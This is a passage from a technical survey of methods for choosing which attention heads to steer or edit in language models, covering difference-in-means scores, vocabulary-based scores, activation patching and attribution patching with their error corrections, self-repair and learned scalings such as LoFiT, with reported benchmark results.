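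| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the ranking. In the paper's main text, the probe-selected heads are steered along the probe's direction, but in the appendix they are steered along the same difference in means that COMPASS uses. If the appendix is right, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the choice of heads. Even then, the probe picks heads from all layers and COMPASS only from late ones, so the gap could be mostly due to layer depth.

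The random-head control is more informative because it stays within the chosen band. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, Dutta and colleagues kept the band and α fixed and changed either the heads or the direction:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Top eight heads, correctness direction | 45.0% |
| Eight random heads from the same band, correctness direction | 41.1% |
| Top eight heads, random direction of the same length | 39.7% |

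Both the heads and the direction seem to matter, but the evidence is limited. The gap between top-ranked and random heads is 3.9 points, or about 20 of the 500 questions, on one model and one benchmark. Unsteered accuracy also differs by 1.6 points between this experiment (40.8%) and the main comparison (42.4%), which is nearly half the gap.

The random-head control also doesn't match the strength of the edit. A head scores highly under COMPASS partly because W_O^h σθ is long, so at a fixed α the top eight heads probably add more to the residual stream than eight random ones. Dutta and colleagues equalise the total added length when they compare bands, but fix only α in the head control. Repeating the head control at equal total length would show whether alignment with u matters beyond the size of the edit.

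The gain is larger on GSM8K, and a few heads account for most of it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.0% without steering in this test, 75.1% with one head steered, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight.

### Does COMPASS do more than change the first word?

In the data used to compute u, most correct answers begin with "To" and most incorrect ones with "$". The prompt asks for an answer without working, so a model that opens with "To find the total" has started to work the problem out anyway. This helps, since Llama-3.1-8B scores 83.4% on GSM8K when prompted to reason step by step, almost the same as with COMPASS. Steered replies are also longer. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the average reply grew from 22 to 68 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 3 to 51 for Gemma4-12B.

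Dutta and colleagues describe the effect as making the model derive an answer instead of stating one. This is almost the only possible explanation when the edit is confined to the last layer, as in the best band for Llama-3.1-8B. No later attention layer can pass the added vector to other tokens, so the edit can affect the rest of the reply only by changing which tokens the model writes.

Later tokens might matter too, not only the first. One could test this by starting the unsteered model's reply with "To" and letting it continue, but the ablations do not include that test. Reversing the direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K to 46.8%, but this doesn't show whether later tokens matter, because pushing the model towards "$" and an immediate answer would probably lower accuracy as well.

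My reading of these results would be too generous if it treated the eight heads as the place where the model reasons.

They support the narrower claim that the score finds heads where a fixed vector can shift a chosen token. That is useful when the first token largely decides how the reply will go. A behaviour such as flattery, which can appear anywhere in a reply, has no obvious u. The contrast with ChainSearch fits this account. That model always writes out its search, so steering could not improve its answers just by getting it to show its working.

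### Scores built from the vocabulary

Two other methods compare head outputs with directions in the unembedding matrix, but neither starts from a difference in means.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of words for a concept, such as the names of countries. Each word has a direction in the unembedding matrix. An algorithm picks the direction that best matches a head's contributions across many prompts, subtracts the part that direction explains, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the fraction of its output that the chosen directions explain together. Because the score is a fraction, it measures how specialised the head is, not how large its output is.

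The ranking was tested by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs and comparing the effect with that of reversing ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. In Mistral-7B, reversing as few as eight chosen heads clearly reduced accuracy on trivia questions whose answer is a country, and reduced it less on other questions. Reversing random sets had little effect. With 32 heads chosen for toxic words, toxic replies on one benchmark fell to 49% of their original number, compared with 95% for random heads. The random sets are a stricter control than most, though the edit depends on what each head computes and is not a fixed vector.

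Tallini and colleagues use the same score to choose heads for fixed-vector steering. When they changed only the selection of heads, leaving out their restriction on the steering vector, the chosen heads beat the same number of probe-selected heads in seven of nine model-task combinations. On Mistral-7B, the toxicity rate fell from 0.237 to 0.003, compared with 0.102 for probe-selected heads. But perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased from 7.2 to 13.0, compared with 8.1 for probe-selected heads. The method also requires a behaviour with a recognisable vocabulary.

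*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) presents LOCOS, a method for finding heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer is not a literal copy of the words they attend to. LOCOS splits a head's contribution by source token and takes the dot product of each part with the unembedding direction of the correct answer. The score is the total from the passage that contains the fact minus the total from an equal length of other text, so a head gets no credit if it favours the answer regardless of what it attends to.

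Knocking out the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while knocking out random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. When the heads were chosen by attention weights alone, the overlap fell only to 0.148, so scoring what the heads write as well helped here. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the attention-only score worked better, and knocking out its top 20 heads cut the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

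LOCOS relies on the same direct path to the logits as COMPASS, and its top heads also tend to sit in late layers. To check whether this was an artefact, Gema and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B. A tuned lens is a trained map that translates a vector from an intermediate layer into the terms of the final one. With it, the top heads were still concentrated in late layers. The top ten heads found by activation patching, which doesn't assume a direct path, were also in the upper layers of the two models they tried. Late layers therefore seem to matter for retrieval, but COMPASS has had no comparable check.

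## Ranking heads by patching, knockout and gradient estimates

To measure how a head affects later layers, an experimenter changes the head's output, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the model's answers before and after. Probe accuracy and activation differences do not show this effect. Measuring this effect exactly takes a separate run for every head, but gradients can approximate it for all heads at once.

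### The indirect effect of a head

Take a contrastive pair with an original input x, on which the model does not show the behaviour, and a contrasting input x′, on which it does. A head's output is z on the first and z′ on the second. Let M(z) be the log-probability margin on x when the model runs normally. Let M(z′) be the margin on the same x when z′ replaces z at this one head and all later layers respond freely. The head's indirect effect is

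IE = M(z′) − M(z)

Suppose x is a prompt for a prose reply, x′ is a prompt for a verse reply, and the margin compares a verse reply with a prose one. If the margin is −12 before the swap and −9 after it, the indirect effect is +3. The model would still write prose, but the swap has multiplied the odds of the verse reply against the prose one by e³, or about 20.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use this effect to choose heads for steering, but they leave M(z) out of their printed formula. Because M(z) is the same for every head, leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but a positive score no longer means that the swap helped.

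*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) ranks components by the absolute value of their average effect, which suits a search for components that affect a behaviour in either direction. Choosing heads for steering also requires the sign of the effect, because patching a head with a negative effect pushes the model away from the target.

Taking the absolute value before rather than after averaging over pairs can also change the ranking. A head with an effect of +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half has a signed average of zero and an average absolute effect of 2. The model's answers depend on that head, but it is a poor place to add a fixed vector that has to work on every prompt.

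### Activation patching and knockout

Activation patching measures the indirect effect directly. The experimenter runs the model on x′ and stores every head's output, runs it on x to get the normal margin, and then reruns x once per head with that head's stored z′ in place of z. With 1,024 heads and 100 pairs, this takes 102,400 patched runs, and the model must score both replies in each one.

Testing heads one at a time is slow but feasible. It becomes infeasible for smaller components such as neurons, and most gradient methods were designed to solve that problem. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

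A head has one output per token, so the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to patch. Patching at every token requires two prompts whose tokens line up, which is one reason to build pairs that differ in a single word. Patching only at the last token avoids this requirement but misses anything the head does at earlier tokens.

The inserted value can also be an average. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the model a prompt of worked examples with shuffled labels, which usually makes its answers worse. It then replaces one head's output at the last token with that head's average output over correctly labelled prompts, and ranks heads by the change in the probability of the right answer. This is closer to fixed-vector steering than ordinary patching is, because the same vector goes into every prompt.

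Knockout needs no contrasting input. The experimenter sets z to zero, or to an average value, and measures

M(0) − M(z)

Patching measures how the model's output changes when a head takes its value from the contrasting input, while knockout measures the effect of removing the head's current output. The two can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose the margin is twice a head's one-number output, and knockout sets that output to 0. Head A outputs 3 on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing, while knocking it out lowers the margin by 6. Head B outputs 0 on the original input and 2 on the contrasting one, so patching it raises the margin by 4, while knocking it out changes nothing. Head B is the better candidate for steering, but a knockout ranking would put it below head A.

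Many heads have little measurable effect when knocked out individually. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing half of those improved it. Measuring a log-probability margin instead of translation quality would distinguish more heads, but many of the rest are probably dispensable individually because other heads do similar work.

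### Steering one head at a time

The most direct test is to apply the intended edit to each head separately and measure the behaviour each time. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses this test to choose heads for PASTA, a method that makes a model pay more attention to a passage the user has highlighted.

PASTA edits a head's attention weights but not its value vectors. It multiplies the weight on every token outside the highlighted passage by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A head that gave the passage 10% of its attention now gives it 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%.

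Zhang, Singh and colleagues choose heads using 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or accepting a newly stated fact. They steer each head alone, rank the heads by performance on each task, and keep those in the top k of every ranking. On LLaMA-7B, k = 400 leaves 53 heads. Four unrelated rankings would share about 24 heads by chance, so the rankings overlap somewhat, but not closely.

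Steering the selected heads raised LLaMA-7B's average score across the four tasks from 67.3 to 95.5. When the researchers selected heads without using the evaluated task, the average was still 85.9. On the JSON task, steering every head was worse than steering none. They compared their selection with all heads, whole layers and single heads, but not with random sets of the same size.

Trial steering takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) puts the total for Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 examples at more than a million forward passes, and cuts the number of examples to 10 or 11 per benchmark to make PASTA practical as a baseline. If each example simply passes or fails, ten examples allow only 11 different scores for 1,024 heads, so many heads tie, as they do with probe accuracy. Li, Niu and colleagues report that PASTA's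 original search takes about two hours, while choosing heads by the movement of their key vectors takes one to two minutes.

Searching by layer first reduces the number of tests. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) steers all the heads in one layer together, picks the best layers, and then tests single heads only within those. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, picking 6 layers means 224 tests instead of 1,024. This search can miss a good head if steering the other heads in its layer does harm.

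Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, steer selected heads, as PASTA does, but select them by knockout instead of by trial steering. They set each head's output to zero on 300 fact-checking examples and score the head by the average absolute change in the model's uncertainty about its verdict. Because the change is absolute, the score doesn't distinguish heads that make the model more certain from heads that make it less certain. It also measures the effect of removing a head, not the effect of steering it.

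### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all the indirect effects without running a patch for each head. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the head's output, taken on the original input. A first-order Taylor expansion around z gives

M(z′) ≈ M(z) + g · (z′ − z)

and subtracting M(z) from both sides gives the estimate

IE ≈ g · (z′ − z)

The difference is the patched value minus the original value. Kramár and colleagues print it in this order, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print it reversed, as original minus contrasting. For example, if the margin is 2z and the patch moves z from 1 to 3, the margin rises by 4. The correct formula gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and the reversed one gives −4. Taking the K highest scores from the reversed formula would therefore select the heads whose patches most reduce the wanted behaviour, though a ranking by absolute size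 would not change. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the heads they chose by attribution patching steer about as well as those chosen by exact patching.

Each pair takes two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass, which gives g at every head. For multi-token replies, scoring both replies in one batch counts as a single pass. Exact patching would take more than a thousand forward passes for the same pair.

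The estimate is good when the margin is close to a straight line between z and z′. A common exception involves the softmax in a later layer. Suppose the head's output helps a later head choose between two tokens, A and B, and attention to A adds up to 4 to the margin. With only two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so

M = 4 × sigmoid(s)

where s is the score of A minus the score of B, and the first head's output sets s.

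| Patch moves s | Gradient at the start | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| from −8 to 2 | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 3.52 |
| from 2 to −8 | 0.42 | −4.20 | −3.52 |

In the first row, the estimate is almost exact. In the second, the later head starts with almost no attention on A. The sigmoid is flat there, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate is about 260 times too small. A head with one of the largest effects in the network could therefore rank near the bottom.

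The last row shows the same patch in reverse, starting from the input on which the later head does attend to A. The estimate is then only 19% too large. Running attribution patching in both directions takes little compute and can reveal errors, since a large disagreement means that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation of the kind in the second row above. They describe it for queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. A query feeds directly into a softmax, and when the softmax is saturated, its gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing the query.

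One way to correct gradient estimates of patching effects is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, take the resulting change in attention weights, and use the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On Pythia-12B, it removed most of the serious false negatives among attention components.

This fix does not improve rankings based on head outputs, because z comes after the head's own softmax and so avoids that source of error. Saturated attention in later heads can still cause errors, as in the worked example, and the fix does not recompute attention in those heads.

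The other cause is cancellation. A head affects the logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 32-layer model where the whole −1.98 passes through one layer, blocking that layer reveals the direct effect of 2.0. The averaged score rises from 0.02 to about 0.08, which is closer to the truth and less likely to be overlooked. GradDrop needs 32 extra backward passes in this model.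 It also loses the sign of the effect, so it is better suited to finding important heads than to choosing heads for steering in a particular direction.

AtP\* combines the two fixes, but the paper that introduces it recommends using even this method only as a first filter, followed by exact patching of the components with the highest estimates. Rechecking the top 100 of 1,024 heads takes 100 patched runs per prompt pair and removes false positives. The paper checks for false negatives by patching random groups of the remaining components together. If no group has much effect, the filter is unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect.

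### More accurate estimates

More recent work tries to correct the estimate itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = z′ − z and H the matrix of second derivatives of the margin,

IE ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The extra term measures how the slope changes along the patch. Differentiating the gradient once more gives this term without writing out H. When a single correction is not enough, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at points between z and z′ and multiplies the average by δ, which gives the exact effect with enough points.

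In the saturated example, the second-order term raises the estimate only from 0.013 to 0.080, because the curve is flat at the start and its curvature there is also small. Using ten gradients along the path instead gives 3.54, which is almost exactly right.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence that names two people and repeats one of them, then has to supply the other name. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact. The GIM method changes how gradients pass through parts of the network such as the softmax.

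| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run | 30.6% |
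| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run | 71.4% |

The corrections help substantially on the indirect-object task in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step increases the error. GIM does badly throughout, but its designers built it to score connections between components rather than heads. Relevance patching, which replaces gradients with special propagation rules, is not in the comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

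The corrections help least on the factual task, where attribution patching is least accurate. They barely change the errors there, which is odd because both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Ten steps may be too few for these patches, or the estimates and the reference may measure slightly different changes.

The compute required is a bigger objection to using these corrections for heads. Attribution patching covers all heads with one backward pass, but each correction needs separate backward passes for every head. Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, and the one-step correction at 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, and a forward pass uses less compute than a backward pass, so patching every head exactly takes less compute than correcting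 the estimate for every head.

The experiments are still useful for showing how errors affect a ranking. Zhang and Wang compare the estimated order of heads with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B. Without ties, the estimate therefore puts between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads for the indirect-object task. But one head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

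Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were off by that much.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses some exact patches to correct the remaining estimates, to save compute. Attribution patching's error for a given component tends to be similar across prompts of one task, so the method patches some heads exactly on calibration prompts, averages each head's error, and adds that average to the head's estimates on new prompts.

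On factual completion, this correction cut the error in heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But on the indirect-object task it raised the error by 52% on Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the calibration measured mostly heads with large estimates, whose errors were not typical. The correction also showed no clear improvement in finding the ten heads with the largest effects. More accurate estimates do not necessarily change the ranking of heads, and only the ranking matters for choosing them. By the paper's projections, the calibration saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, which is more than many head searches use. For a short search, it is simpler to recheck the top heads exactly.

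### Gradient scores without a contrast

A gradient can also score heads when there is no contrasting input. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a mask ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. Their score is the average absolute slope of the model's loss L with respect to the mask. Since the head's output is ξz, the chain rule gives

Iₕ = average of |∂L/∂ξ| = average of |z · ∂L/∂z|

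This score is equivalent to attribution patching with zero as the patched value. Setting z′ = 0 in g · (z′ − z) gives −g · z, which matches the score in absolute value when g is the gradient of the loss instead of the margin. The score therefore estimates the effect of knocking out a head, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

Michel and colleagues used gradient scores to prune heads, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, an early language model, before performance fell noticeably. This worked better than pruning by each head's measured knockout effect. However, the gradient score reflects small changes in the loss, while the knockouts measured only translation quality or accuracy, so the result doesn't show that an estimate is better than the exact value. Pruning also tests the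 lowest-ranked heads, not the highest-ranked ones that steering depends on.

Fine-tuning raises a different problem, since nobody knows in advance what the training will change. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, choose heads for models that process images as well as text. They build on LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices A and B. For a small change δθ in any trainable weights θ, the loss ℓ changes by about

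Δℓ ≈ ∇ℓ · δθ

The loss falls most steeply in the direction δθ = −∇ℓ, and the predicted change for this step is −‖∇ℓ‖². Training a head with a large squared gradient should therefore reduce the loss quickly at the start.

Luo and colleagues score each head by attaching the smallest possible LoRA addition to its value vectors, at the image tokens only. They set A to random numbers, shared by all heads in a layer, and each head's own B to zero, so the model's output does not change at first. The head's score is the squared length of the gradient with respect to its B, summed over a set of examples. This takes S backward passes for S examples, while testing N heads one by one would take N × S evaluations of the loss.

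The number of heads selected from each layer depends on the total score of that layer's heads, so the method does not simply take the highest-scoring heads. Within a layer, it favours high-scoring heads whose gradients differ from one another. This partly addresses the problem that the top heads may all perform the same function.

These gradient scores differ mainly in the change they assume:

| Score | Assumed change | Predicted effect |
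|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | z moves to its value on the contrasting input | g · (z′ − z) |
| Pruning score of Michel and colleagues | z moves to zero | size of g · z |
| Score for a planned steering vector | z moves by αv | α(g · v) |
| Fine-tuning score of Luo and colleagues | the head's value weights move in the best direction for training | squared length of the gradient |

A head can rank high in one row and low in another. For example, if g is long but perpendicular to v, fine-tuning the head could work well, while adding v there would have almost no effect. The fine-tuning score also describes only the first step of training, and a head's gradient can change a lot afterward.

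### Self-repair

Even an exact knockout can misrepresent a head's role, because later components often change their output and make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed a whole attention layer, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compare two quantities. The direct effect is what a head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. The other quantity is the change in that logit when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair is the gap between them:

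self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The knockout score then reflects less than half of what the head normally contributes.

Part of this is a by-product of normalisation. The model divides the final residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output no other component reads, the logit changes by

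(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Losing a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% shift in normalisation hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zeroing a head's output changes the length of the residual stream more than replacing it with an average does, so the choice of knockout affects the score.

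Some neurons in later MLP layers also partly cancel what a head writes, and they cancel less once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In other cases, a second head takes over. On the indirect-object task, "backup" heads start to copy the missing name when the heads that normally do so are removed.

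Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varies widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head, so it can change the heads' ranking as well as their scores. Sometimes the later layers overcompensate, and removing a head makes the correct token more likely. Rushing and Nanda still expect the most important heads to stand out, because a few heads have far larger effects than the rest. A knockout ranking is more likely to be wrong about heads near the cut-off.

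Self-repair may also help explain why single knockouts gave Michel and colleagues a poor pruning order. A head looks dispensable while its backup is intact, but not once the backup has been removed. Removing heads in groups would expose such pairs, but it would require testing far more combinations.

For steering, a low knockout score is therefore weak evidence against a head. Adding a vector leaves the head's normal contribution in place, so backup heads have no missing output to replace. Later layers may still partly cancel the addition. Rushing and Nanda found heads that write less of their usual output when a copy of it is already in the stream they read. A second head doing the same job might also write less when a steering vector is added. Trial steering and patching include such reactions in their measurements because the later layers run on the changed stream.

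## Ranking heads by learned scalings and gates

Trial steering needs a separate evaluation for every head. Learned scalings avoid this by giving each head's output a trainable multiplier and training all the multipliers together to improve the model's performance on a task. The trained multiplier, or its magnitude, is the head's score. Because the multipliers train together, each head's score also depends on the other heads' multipliers.

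### How LoFiT chooses heads

Yin and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train twice. In the first round, they rescale every head's output entry by entry:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

A is a vector of the same length as z, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An entry of 0 in A leaves that part of the output unchanged, 1 doubles it and −1 removes it. Training minimises

task loss + λ × (sum of |A| over all entries of all heads)

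The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps an entry near zero unless changing it lowers the task loss enough. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads with 128 entries each, for a total of 131,072 multipliers, which all start as tiny random values. A head's score is ‖A‖, the length of its vector.

Yin and colleagues use the multipliers only to rank the heads, then discard them all. In the second round, they train a new offset vector v at each of the K highest-scoring heads, using the edit z ← z + v and the same examples.

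### Why a large multiplier may not mark a good place for an offset

When training starts, the slope of the loss L with respect to one entry of A is

average of z · ∂L/∂z

over tokens and examples, where z is the matching entry of the head's output. Michel and colleagues use nearly the same product to prune heads, but they take absolute values before averaging. In LoFiT the signs remain, so the effects cancel if amplifying an entry helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the rest. The penalty holds the entry near zero unless the average is larger than λ in size. A large ‖A‖ therefore marks a head whose output is consistently too weak or too strong for the task.

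For an offset, the slope is the average of ∂L/∂z, without the factor z. Two invented heads, each with a one-number output on two prompts, show how far the two slopes can diverge:

| Head | Output on the two prompts | ∂L/∂z on the two prompts | Slope for scaling | Slope for an offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 | −1 |

Head P carries information that changes with the prompt. Amplifying its output helps on both prompts, while adding a constant helps on one and hurts on the other. Head Q's output should be raised by the same amount on both prompts, which a multiplier cannot do because it moves the two outputs in opposite directions. LoFiT ranks heads by their learned scalings, so it would choose P, although Q is the better place for an offset. The outputs of real heads have many entries and probably mix the two cases, so the mismatch should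 usually be milder.

The size of a multiplier is also an imperfect guide to its benefit. If a multiplier of 0.2 on one head lowers the loss by 0.20, and a multiplier of 0.5 on another lowers it by 0.13, the second head ranks higher even though it helps less. The norm also discards the sign, so a head that training switches off entirely scores as high as one that it doubles. The top K can therefore include heads that interfere with the task.

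### LoFiT's comparison of selection rules

Yin and colleagues tested the ranking by training offsets at heads chosen in five ways, always editing about 3% of the heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B). For the offset-norm rule, they trained an offset at every head, kept the heads with the longest offsets and then retrained. For the whole-layer rule, they trained one probe per layer on the outputs of all its heads. They scored TruthfulQA by MC1, and MQuAKE and CLUTRR by the percentage of exactly correct answers. In MQuAKE, the model must reason from a newly stated, counterfactual fact, and in CLUTRR it must work out family relationships from a short story.

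| Model | Task | Learned scaling | Probe accuracy | Offset norm | Random heads | Whole layers by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-7B | MQuAKE | 69.4 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-7B | CLUTRR | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 46.6 | 52.6 |
| Llama 2-7B | MQuAKE | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
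| Llama 2-7B | CLUTRR | 89.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 56.5 | 40.1 | 54.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | MQuAKE | 76.2 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 67.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | CLUTRR | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| Average | | 73.4 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Learned scaling has the best average and is best or tied for best in six of the nine rows. Probe accuracy beats it on MQuAKE with Llama 2-7B, and random heads beat it on CLUTRR with Llama 2-13B. Random heads also beat probe-selected heads on CLUTRR in all three models.

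The four-point lead over random heads varies by task, averaging 6.4 points on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on MQuAKE and 0.5 on CLUTRR. Two of the nine rows account for more than half of the total lead. The learned-scaling results are averages over two random seeds, and the table gives no measure of spread. One point on CLUTRR is four or five of the 450 test questions. I would therefore not conclude much from the 1.5-point lead over probe accuracy, but the lead over random heads looks real on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE.

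Some of the lead that LoFiT's heads have over random heads may come from choosing good layers. The heads LoFiT selects cluster in runs of neighbouring layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. Yin and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of random heads from every layer and drawing more from the more important layers, and both did worse than uniform draws. Neither draw matches the layers of the selected heads, so neither controls for layer.

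On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B, training the edit improved the score far more than changing the heads did. Inference-time intervention, which adds fixed vectors at probe-selected heads, scored 33.4. Training offsets at probe-selected heads raised this to 57.1, and switching to LoFiT's heads added one more point. This comparison used few heads. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy kept rising until Yin and colleagues edited 10% to 20% of the heads, so the choice of heads might matter less when more are edited.

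Heads chosen for one task can be poor choices for another. On TruthfulQA, training offsets at heads selected for a different task lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B this could be worse than using random heads. On CLUTRR, however, heads selected for other tasks worked about as well as those selected for CLUTRR.

The weak result for offset norm is surprising, since that rule scores heads by the same kind of edit that the final model uses. Yin and colleagues suspect overfitting. An offset can add something new that happens to fit a few hundred examples, while a multiplier can only scale the existing output. The scale of a head's outputs may also contribute, because it is arbitrary and affects ‖v‖, as it does the raw distance between means, but not A, which is a ratio.

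Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained scalings and additive vectors on the same objective, mostly at the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. When they refitted the additive vectors five times on one prompt, the directions differed each time, but the ranking of sites by change in norm varied less. If the same holds for heads, ranking them by the norm of their additive vectors could be fairly repeatable but still pick poor places to edit.

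Their experiments also show that adding a vector can work better than scaling by a single multiplier. The task was to flip the model between a correct and an incorrect capital city, scored 0 when every flip succeeds and lower for larger failures. On new prompts, additive vectors scored −0.12 and single multipliers −1.57. Across many settings, though, the two methods had about the same trade-off between success and side effects.

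### Gates that switch heads off

Learned multipliers on heads are older than LoFiT. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used them to prune translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They multiplied each head's output by a single gate g and penalised the number of nonzero gates. This count, the L0 norm, changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

Their solution was to make each gate random during training. They draw a value between 0 and 1 from an adjustable distribution, stretch the range slightly beyond both ends, and clip anything outside back to 0 or 1. The result, known as a Hard Concrete distribution, gives the gate a real chance of being exactly zero. That chance varies smoothly with the distribution's parameters, so gradient descent can minimise

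translation loss + λ × Σ P(g ≠ 0)

where the sum is the expected number of open gates. A larger λ closes more of them. In practice almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, which turns the scores into a yes-or-no selection.

In an English-to-Russian model, Voita and colleagues closed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. On film subtitles, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points. But the encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over functions from the closed ones. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. An open gate therefore shows that a head is useful after retraining, but the head may not have mattered before.

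### Causal Head Gating

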